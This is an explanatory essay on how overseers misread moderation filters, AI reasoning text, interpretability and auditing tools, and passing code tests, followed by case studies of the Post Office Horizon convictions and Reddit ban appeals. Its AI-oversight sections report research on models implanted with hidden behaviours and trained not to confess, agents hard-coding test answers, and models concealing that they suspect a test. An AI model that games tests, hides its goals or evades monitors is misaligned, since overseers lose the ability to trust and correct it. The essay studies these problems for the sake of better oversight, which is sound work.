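When a keyword filter removes a harmless comment, it may be unclear whether the moderator who wrote the rule foresaw this. Surely nobody wanted to ban "entrenched", but other cases are harder to judge. AutoModerator removed a comment in which a self-described "europoor" joked about his body fat, because "europoor" was on a racism filter. The moderator who listed the word may not have foreseen such a joke, or may have expected it and left a colleague to restore such comments. One would have to ask the moderator what she expected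 the rule to catch to know which.

A lack of disputes doesn't prove that a rule works as intended. In some political communities, AutoModerator removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" because of the word "idiot", and human moderators rarely reversed these removals. The moderators may have approved of the strict filter, or they may never have looked at what it removed.

### When a language model interprets the rule

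In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, in which a large language model judges whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a rule moderators wrote in plain language. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities and made it available to newly created ones, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Rules Hub and two other new tools are eventually supposed to take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. Reddit says it won't change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators (The Next Web, 2026, *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*).

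Moderators can choose whether Rules Hub removes a suspected violation, filters it or sends it to a queue for review. They can also test a rule on older posts before switching it on, so Reddit now offers a form of the dry run that Song and colleagues built as a prototype. Reddit says, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, that moderators will also be able to review logs and insights about how their rules perform.

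With Rules Hub, the fitness moderator could write "No posts about using steroids". A competent language model would not mistake "strength" for a drug, and she would have no syntax to misread. But she could still be wrong about how the model will interpret her sentence. Suppose a man writes that he quit steroids five years ago and asks how to train now. A keyword filter for "steroids" would remove his post, and she could predict that by reading the rule. The model might remove it or leave it, and either decision would fit her sentence. If she only wanted to stop people from trading advice on doses, she may expect the model to remove only those posts, although her rule doesn't say so.

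Written rules often leave out what moderators look for. *Decoding the Rule Book*, a study of 60 subreddits, trained models on past moderation decisions to find the wording that predicts a removal. The fantasy football community, for example, officially bans threads specific to a user's own team, and the study found that phrases such as "thinking about" predicted removal there. Experienced moderators may recognize such posts at a glance, but a model given only the official rule has to infer where they draw the line, and the moderators may not notice how much the rule leaves out.

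The effects of repairing a rule are also harder to predict when a model interprets it. When a keyword filter makes an error, the moderator can delete the word responsible and know that it will cause no more removals. If a model misinterprets her rule, she can reword it, but the new wording may also change decisions about posts she hadn't considered, so she would have to repeat the dry run after every revision. *Asking For It* (2025) presents models that predict which of a community's rules a comment breaks, and suggests using them to simulate such revisions and to compare a community's stated rules with what its moderators enforce.

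A successful dry run also guarantees less when a language model applies the rule. A keyword filter that leaves up an old post will leave up an identical one next month unless someone edits the rule. A language model may produce a different decision for a post that makes the same point in other words, and how it applies the rule could change if Reddit switched to a newer model. A moderator who thinks of Rules Hub as a better keyword filter might see 200 correct decisions in a preview and expect the same results indefinitely.

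The launch reports give no error rates for Rules Hub. The closest published evidence comes from Alipour and colleagues, who gave six language models a community's name, description and rules, along with a comment, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 when only humans had handled the comment and nobody had disputed the decision. It scored 0.51, barely above guessing, when human moderators had disagreed with one another.

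Those models were far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and they saw only the comment, without the surrounding conversation. But a stronger model would not necessarily do much better on the disputed comments, because the moderators had not agreed on what their rules meant. Disputed posts like these are the most useful ones for a moderator to include in a preview of Rules Hub. If her team still can't agree on them, she has no settled intent for the model to follow, and it would be safer for Rules Hub to send such posts to the queue than to remove them.

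## Misreading the tools used to inspect AI systems

A moderator who uses Rules Hub has to predict what a language model will do with a post. People who oversee AI systems often need to know why a model did something, which they can't observe directly. They can read the text a model writes while it works on a problem, probe its outputs or internal activity with tools, or test its finished work.

| Evidence | What it records | What an overseer may take it to show |
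|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Sentences the model wrote before its answer | How the model reached the answer |
| Output of an auditing tool | The model's response to an unusual prompt, or a pattern in its internal activity | A hidden goal, or the cause of something the model did |
| Test result | Whether the work passed certain checks | Whether the work is correct |

Someone who misreads this evidence may wrongly flag a model, judging that it misbehaved or made an error when it didn't, or may miss a real problem. Only a wrongful flag can become a sanction error, and only if someone acts on it, for example by blocking the model's action or penalizing it in training. Experiments on these tools have mostly measured misunderstanding or missed problems, and they stop before anyone imposes a sanction.

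### Guessing which sentence led to which

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers assume that the earlier sentences explain the later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

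The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school math problems, and split the 30 reasoning texts into sentences. To test whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so only the deletion could change the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the target depended on the deleted sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored ratings in between. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and found no mistakes.

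The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin without the correct sentence. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

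One question concerned a man called James who runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" made a difference, but deleting the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 meters, did not, probably because the model could still get the figure from the problem itself. A reader would naturally expect the restatement to matter more.

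The example also shows a limit of the deletion test. If a fact appears in two places, deleting one copy may change nothing, even if the model normally uses that copy. A participant who chose the restatement might therefore have been right about where the number came from but wrong about what deleting that sentence would do. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effect of a deletion in easy math problems, but not that they would misunderstand a sentence in which a model plans to cheat.

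Overseers often care about what caused an action. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a folder and deletes a file that the user needed. Its reasoning text includes the sentence "The user probably won't check this folder", and the overseer concludes that the agent deleted the file because it expected to get away with it. If the agent would have deleted the file without that sentence too, the deletion may have been an ordinary mistake. A penalty for carelessness might then be fair, but a penalty for deception would be a sanction error. Levy and colleagues show that people often misjudge this kind of dependence. Their participants did not judge misconduct, so it is only a plausible guess that an overseer would go on to infer a bad motive and punish it.

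### How text can help a model without explaining its answer

Reasoning text improves a model's answers, but *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can do so without describing how the model reached them. Because the text is useful, readers may mistake it for such a description.

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes each token using only the text so far. (Models store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the text.) The paper compares this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down whatever she needed to continue, but she might leave out most of her thinking and use abbreviations that a visitor would misunderstand.

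Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the sixth number, a program multiplies pairs of earlier ones and adds the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The program needs the first five numbers, but someone who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" would not learn how it combined them. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. It would still get the right answer, but a reader who took the notes at face value would be wrong about every number.

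Overseers can miss a fault when the text is incomplete, because something the model never wrote down may have influenced its answer. Levy and colleagues cite several experiments in which this happened. If words work differently for the model than for the reader, an alarming phrase may have little to do with what the model does next, and overseers could also wrongly flag the model. The paper's coding example shows that this is possible, but not how often a model's words have a private meaning.

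Defenders of reasoning text reply that it can reveal misconduct without describing a whole computation. If a coding agent writes that it will pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and its code does that, an overseer can be confident it cheated without knowing which sentence led to which. The whiteboard comparison supports this reply. Part of any plan too long to work out in one interval has to be written on the board, so a model is more likely to reveal its plan during a complicated task than during a simple one. Safety researchers have found the text useful for monitoring models, especially on complex tasks.

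This advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic researchers worry that reading a model's outputs and reasoning will catch fewer problems in the future. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The main danger is that overseers will miss faults, because innocent-looking text becomes weaker evidence that a model behaved well. Text that describes cheating is still as incriminating as before if the model then cheats.

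### How often people find errors in sound reasoning

Few experiments measure wrongful flags and missed faults separately. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did so with 800 participants. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of a situation, then an AI model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable and the model's reasoning. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the reasoning and left the rest intact. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

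| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With an important step missing | 39.4% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |

The first row gives the rate of wrongful flags. In the other rows, participants who did not report an error missed a fault, so about 61% missed an omission and 31% missed a contradiction.

As with AI-text detectors, most flags can be wrong when faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 explanations contained a contradiction, readers would flag 69 of those and about 140 of the 900 sound ones, so about two out of three flags would be wrong.

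The 15.5% may be somewhat too high, because half of the model's verdicts disagreed with the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and a participant might reasonably call reasoning faulty if it leads to a verdict that seems wrong. Park and colleagues also found that participants who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error, whether or not the reasoning contained one. An overseer who dislikes a model's conclusion may therefore be more likely to find fault with sound reasoning. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" also made participants less likely to report errors, but hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model.

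The experiment directly shows that people sometimes flag sound reasoning. But no one was penalized as a result, so it doesn't show how often an overseer would impose a penalty based on a flag alone.

### Data scientists and charts of what a model has learned

Interpretability tools are supposed to show how a model works, beyond what it writes about itself. Before large language models became common, many of these tools charted how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how well data scientists understood two such tools.

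They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had deliberately damaged the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the chart showed a spike at that age.

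Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One who didn't said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart correctly showed what the model had learned, but the participant took the spike for a sensible fact about people's incomes when it was a sign of bad data. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were interested in, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Each had a printed tutorial that explained the values on the charts, but many were still unsure what the numbers meant.

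The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and others who work with machine learning. About half of them saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important information appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favorably for deployment.

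Most of these mistakes were missed faults. Two of the 11 participants made a different mistake by largely giving up on the tool when it did not provide the explanations they expected. Kaur and colleagues didn't ask anyone to accuse a model of misconduct, so their study provides little evidence about wrongful flags. But it shows that even people with relevant training can confidently misread a correct chart.

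### AI investigators that have useful tools and still fail

Newer auditing tools help investigators, who may themselves be AIs, find hidden behavior in language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such tools. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behavior by training models either on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 combinations (14 × 2 × 2).

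The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end it gave ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
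| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which may reveal things the model has learned not to tell users. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for this tool, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and in two-thirds of those audits it never used the tool. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the most difficult group of models, nine of the 12 tools produced fewer successes than chat alone.

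Sheshadri and colleagues describe a gap between a tool revealing relevant evidence and an investigator using that evidence successfully. One cause is that investigators fail to use the tool, which involves no misreading. Another is that the tool distracts them. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the model far fewer questions themselves, and in half of the audits they used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

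Some investigators misinterpreted the evidence their tools gave them. One model had a hidden behavior of becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Another model had a habit of writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming competition problems, but the investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to discover the habit.

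### Confessions that a tool produces

Honesty steering comes closest to showing how an auditing tool could lead to a wrongful flag. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest responses and calculated the difference. When the model answered a new question, they added this difference to its activity at every token. The investigator then saw the normal answer and the steered answer side by side.

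Steering changes a model's internal activity to resemble its activity during certain honest answers, but what the model then writes can still be false. Steered models often confessed to misalignment (goals or habits their developers would not want) that they did not have. The investigators noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed, and pursued false leads. An overseer who thinks of steering as a truth serum would take such a confession as proof.

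*AuditBench* does not measure how often such false leads end in a wrongful flag. An audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Every model also has an implanted behavior, so the investigator never examines a model it should clear. A test of wrongful flags would need unaltered models and an investigator told to name only behaviors it was confident about. Even then, scoring could be hard, because some models may have real quirks that nobody planted.

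The investigator's misreadings are well documented, but that they lead to sanction errors is an inference. For that to happen, a person would have to believe the investigator's report and act on it without checking. Better investigators may make fewer of these mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how the tool is packaged will matter less as AI agents become more capable.

### Testing an explanation by whether it predicts behavior

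Overseers need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when someone changes the prompt.

One example is a coding error by Gemma, a Google model. A script contained a function, `randomNum`, with inputs named `max` and `min`. Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The explanation that the names misled Gemma had predicted the result of this experiment.

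Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and used them to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about that activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into separate labeled features, such as "government regulation". A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity in ordinary sentences.

Another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a claim that a certain change to the prompt would change the model's behavior, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. For the true claims, the change had raised or lowered the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and for the false ones by no more than 15. An investigator had thought all the false claims worth testing, so they were not obviously wrong.

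None of the three tools made Opus 4.8 more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. The result was the same when the researchers replaced Opus 4.8 with models from OpenAI and Google, and when they had another AI spend a night trying to improve how Opus 4.8 used the tools. The tools' output did change its answers, sometimes for the better, but in other cases the output was misleading or left out important information.

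The tools' output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but it rarely connected them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behavior only 0.6% of the time. The reader had to infer the connection, much as Dartmouth's committee inferred that a student had made each page request in the Canvas log.

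Suppose a tool's description of a model's activity includes "being tested" just as the model declines to help with a fraud. An overseer might decide that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, and flag it as deceptive. She could check this by removing the signs of a test from the prompt and seeing whether the model still declines. If it does, the suspicion was there but didn't cause the good behavior, and the flag was wrong. Such checks are cheap. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 in computing fees, although making a test look like ordinary use might be harder than renaming two inputs.

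The experiment measured wrong predictions, not wrongful flags. Its overall scores combine the error of blaming something in the prompt that had no effect with the error of overlooking something that did. An overseer would risk a sanction error only by attributing harmless behavior to a bad motive.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

The natural-language autoencoder is especially easy to misread because its output is fluent sentences about what a model seems to be thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. One language model turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a description. A second model tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

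A description therefore has to carry information about the snapshot, but the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being accurate when a person reads them. In principle, the two models could succeed with a description that misleads people, like the program that adds 10 to all its notes. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods.

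This success is compatible with Karvonen and colleagues' disappointing results. A description can be right that a model registered something, such as the possibility of a test, without showing that this changed what the model did. The same kinds of tools have also helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had implanted, and implanted behaviors may leave clearer traces than those that arise on their own.

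In his December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain how a model works, but that translating internal activity into text is proving practical. The company now monitors deployed models with systems based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.

That position is reasonable if an alert leads someone to examine what the model did. A misleading description then wastes a few minutes, as a false face match does when a detective checks it properly. If an overseer blocks the model's work because of the description alone, the mistake becomes a sanction error. None of these publications reports what share of such alerts are false.

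### Passing tests and code that looks fine

An overseer can test a program written by an AI agent without examining the agent's reasoning or internal activity, but she still has to understand what the test covers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, two under each of three conditions.

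| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible defect | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that reveals the problem |

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass a set of checks before they could hand it in. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

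Participants readily noticed the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

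Most people did more than rely on the automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

- In 6 cases, the participant did nothing beyond the required checks.
- In 23, the participant checked in a general way, for example by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 40, the participant investigated a specific risk related to the requirements. Five of these participants looked at the wrong risk, and the other 35 produced evidence that could reveal the defect.

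The remaining two cases fell outside these groups, and in both the participant fixed the defect.

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant could reveal it by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

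In five of the 35 cases with revealing evidence, the participant chose a good test and the program displayed a wrong result, but she didn't recognize it as wrong. These are the clearest misreadings in the study. In the other 30 cases the participant recognized the defect, though in four of those she failed to fix it.

It is less clear whether the people who relied on passing checks misread them. One explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." If he had forgotten or misunderstood the instructions, he had a false belief about what a pass meant. If he remembered that the checks were limited but couldn't be bothered to look further, he relied on them too much. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and she would have checked more carefully if they had been important. Checking less may have been a sensible use of her time, but the low stakes don't explain why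 so many people were confident in faulty code.

Participants improved after they saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, mainly because they chose and interpreted tests better. Seeing the agent fail may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that the effect wears off quickly.

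All of these failures are missed faults. The main results don't include how often participants found fault with correct code, even though a third of the tasks would have allowed it. A participant could have misread a requirement, run a sensible test and taken the right result for an error. If she wrongly thought canceled charges should count toward the total, for example, she would have seen a lower number than she expected and told the agent to "fix" working code.

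A faulty check could lead to wrongful flags much more often. In the experiment, the comment that came with a failed check pointed to a real defect, so people were right to act on it. If a check were wrong, an overseer who treated every failure as proof of bad work would reject correct code each time the check failed it. If she also used the result as a training penalty, she would be penalizing the agent for her own error. The study does not test this, but participants readily responded to a visible failure, which suggests that many would trust a faulty check.

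## Why wrong sanctions stay hidden and overseers do not learn from them

When a moderator misreads a tool and wrongly bans a user, he disappears from the site just as he would if he had deserved it. Running out of fuel teaches a driver not to misread the gauge again, but a wrong ban has no such visible consequence, so the moderator usually learns of her mistake only if the user appeals and wins.

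### The arithmetic of hidden errors

Suppose the moderators of a large site impose 10,000 sanctions in a year, and 1,000 of them are wrong. One in five of the wrongly sanctioned users appeals, which makes 200 appeals, and half of these succeed. The moderators therefore reverse 100 sanctions. If they treat reversals as a count of their errors, they will think they are wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%:

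apparent error rate = true error rate × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01.

A moderator who imposed 100 of these sanctions made about ten mistakes and will hear about one, or none if a colleague handles the appeals and doesn't tell her the results.

The number of reversals is also a poor guide to whether things are getting better or worse.

| | Wrong sanctions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Reversals | Apparent error rate |
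|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| Twice as many errors, but appealing is harder | 2,000 | 10% | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| Half as many errors, and appealing is easier | 500 | 60% | 50% | 150 | 1.5% |

Users who broke the rules also appeal. If 5% of the 9,000 rightly sanctioned users appeal this year and all those appeals fail, the moderators will see 650 appeals and reject 550. After a few months, a moderator may reasonably expect the next appeal to be unfounded and read it less carefully.

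### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The moderator who banned a user because of the label "reported 12 times" thought that 12 people had complained. Suppose the user appeals. A second moderator misreads the label in the same way and rejects the appeal. The user can't see the reports, so he can't point out that two people sent all 12. The first moderator now believes that two moderators have judged the case independently, although both relied on the same misreading.

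Appeals are therefore better at catching some errors than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 wrong sanctions came from haste and half from misreading the counter, and that each cause led to 100 appeals. A careful reviewer might reverse 90 of the hasty sanctions but only 10 of those based on the counter. Misreading would account for half of the errors but only a tenth of the reversals. Managers who studied the reversals would tell moderators to slow down but would not explain the counter to them.

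### The Post Office's Horizon system

In Britain, faulty accounting software led to hundreds of criminal convictions over about 15 years before a court established what had gone wrong. The Post Office introduced the software, Horizon, in 1999, and Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most post office branches, entered each sale, deposit and pension payment at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

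A shortfall might mean that someone had stolen money, that a clerk had given a customer too much change, or that Horizon's figure was wrong. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes a fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. A branch worker recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 duplicate entries of this kind at 88 branches over five years.

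The Post Office expected subpostmasters to make up shortfalls, and many used their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not match the cash, because they couldn't pay and needed to open the next day. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting, even without evidence of theft. The debt these accounts concealed may not have been real. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided whether to charge the suspect.

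Counts of the convictions vary, partly because public bodies other than the Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, while Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, gives "reportedly more than 900" from 1999 to 2015. The public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams put the total for the whole United Kingdom at about 1,000. Each case could look isolated. Several subpostmasters recalled phoning the Post Office's helpline about a shortfall and hearing that nobody else had the problem.

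### Misunderstanding and withheld knowledge

Post Office investigators generally took Horizon's figure as correct and asked where the money had gone. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, an entry they inserted could look as if someone at the branch had made it. For years, the Post Office wrongly maintained that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts, and so that any entry under a subpostmaster's name must have come from the branch.

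The duplicated £8,000 came from a malfunction, so an investigator who knew only how Horizon was designed to work could still have blamed the branch. The belief about remote access was a misunderstanding of how the system normally ran, because Fujitsu's access was part of it. That belief made the records look like stronger evidence than they were. Dartmouth's committee made a similar mistake when it assumed that only a student could have produced certain entries in a Canvas log. Nobody has established how many Horizon shortfalls came from remote changes.

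Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew more about Horizon's bugs than the courts did. In 2010 staff of both organizations met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and recorded in a note of the meeting that it might affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020.

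Williams concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organization maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Training could have corrected an investigator who honestly believed the data was always accurate, but it would not have made colleagues who knew of faults disclose them.

### How the 2019 judgment exposed the error

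A subpostmaster on trial alone had little chance of showing that Horizon was at fault, because the reports available at the branch were too limited to trace the cause of a shortfall and Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. After 555 subpostmasters sued together, computer experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's internal fault records, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions and that the original Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was far from robust. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), an internal paper written for the Post Office, concluded that the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point", with the one consolation that Fraser considered the current version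 "relatively robust".

The judgment concerned the system and did not decide who had stolen money. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the rest. Nobody reviewed those cases one by one, so some of the people cleared may have been guilty, and the exact number of sanction errors will probably never be known. The law did not cover the about 100 subpostmasters whom the benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's help. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports complaints in July 2026 that the department's reviews of these cases were still delayed.

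### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law made Horizon's errors harder to expose. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone using a computer document as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this section. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal. Since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must prove that it worked. Subpostmasters had difficulty showing a possible fault without Fujitsu's records.

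The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a law to abolish it, but withdrew the proposal after discussions with the minister responsible, who preferred to change the procedural rules for criminal courts (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, complained that this would leave the presumption in place. He cited the minister's own comparison with other countries, according to which France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

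The main objection to abolishing the presumption is practical. Almost every prosecution now includes some computer evidence, and a court could hardly hear an expert on every phone and speed camera. The committee that writes the procedural rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of such a requirement (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026)). It approved draft amendments on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The next set of amendments, in force since October 5, 2026, left the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged, and the presumption remains. A narrower duty to hand over records of known faults would have helped the subpostmasters without requiring proof in every case.

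Abolishing the presumption would do little to prevent misreadings, because the presumption concerns whether a computer worked, not what its output means. The Canvas logs at Dartmouth, for example, could have passed the old test in section 69. The ministry also proposes to exclude from the change evidence that a device only "captured or recorded", such as the contents of a phone, though a detective can misunderstand an accurate phone record as easily as a detector's score.

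### Ban appeals on Reddit

Most appeals have less money and expertise behind them than the Horizon case did. Volunteer moderators on Reddit permanently banned more than 4.9 million users from individual communities in 2021, and they also decide the appeals. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed moderators about how they handle appeals, then designed a new process with the team that runs r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members.

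The moderators wanted to see how a banned user behaved elsewhere on Reddit, whether he understood the rule and whether he accepted responsibility. They were more likely to grant an appeal if he apologized or made an effort to explain himself. They also wanted to talk to users directly, partly because a conversation sometimes revealed that the moderator had made the mistake, for example by missing a joke. Reviewing an appeal this way took time, although a user could submit one in a single sentence.

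AppealMod uses a bot to reply to each appeal with a form. The user copies out the reason for his ban, explains the rule, describes what he did and why, and says how he might act differently in future. He also picks which of five comments the community should allow. Moderators see the appeal only after he has submitted the form. Users took a median of just under five minutes to complete it.

For four months in 2022, Atreja and colleagues randomly assigned users who appealed to the usual process or to AppealMod.

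| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

AppealMod kept 70% of appeals from reaching moderators, who answered a larger share of the rest. The difference in appeals granted was not statistically significant, but so few appeals succeeded that AppealMod's form could have cut the success rate by as much as 40%. Two-thirds of the users whose first message was not toxic also gave up, and the study can't show how many of them had been wrongly banned.

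A granted appeal also doesn't mean that the ban was a mistake, because moderators often gave a second chance to users who had broken a rule and regretted it. The form suits those users, but an innocent user who insists that he did nothing wrong may seem unrepentant. If he apologizes to get back in, the moderator will think the ban was right. One of the Dartmouth students said he had pleaded guilty for a similar reason. Moderators could therefore reverse many wrong bans without learning that any were wrong.

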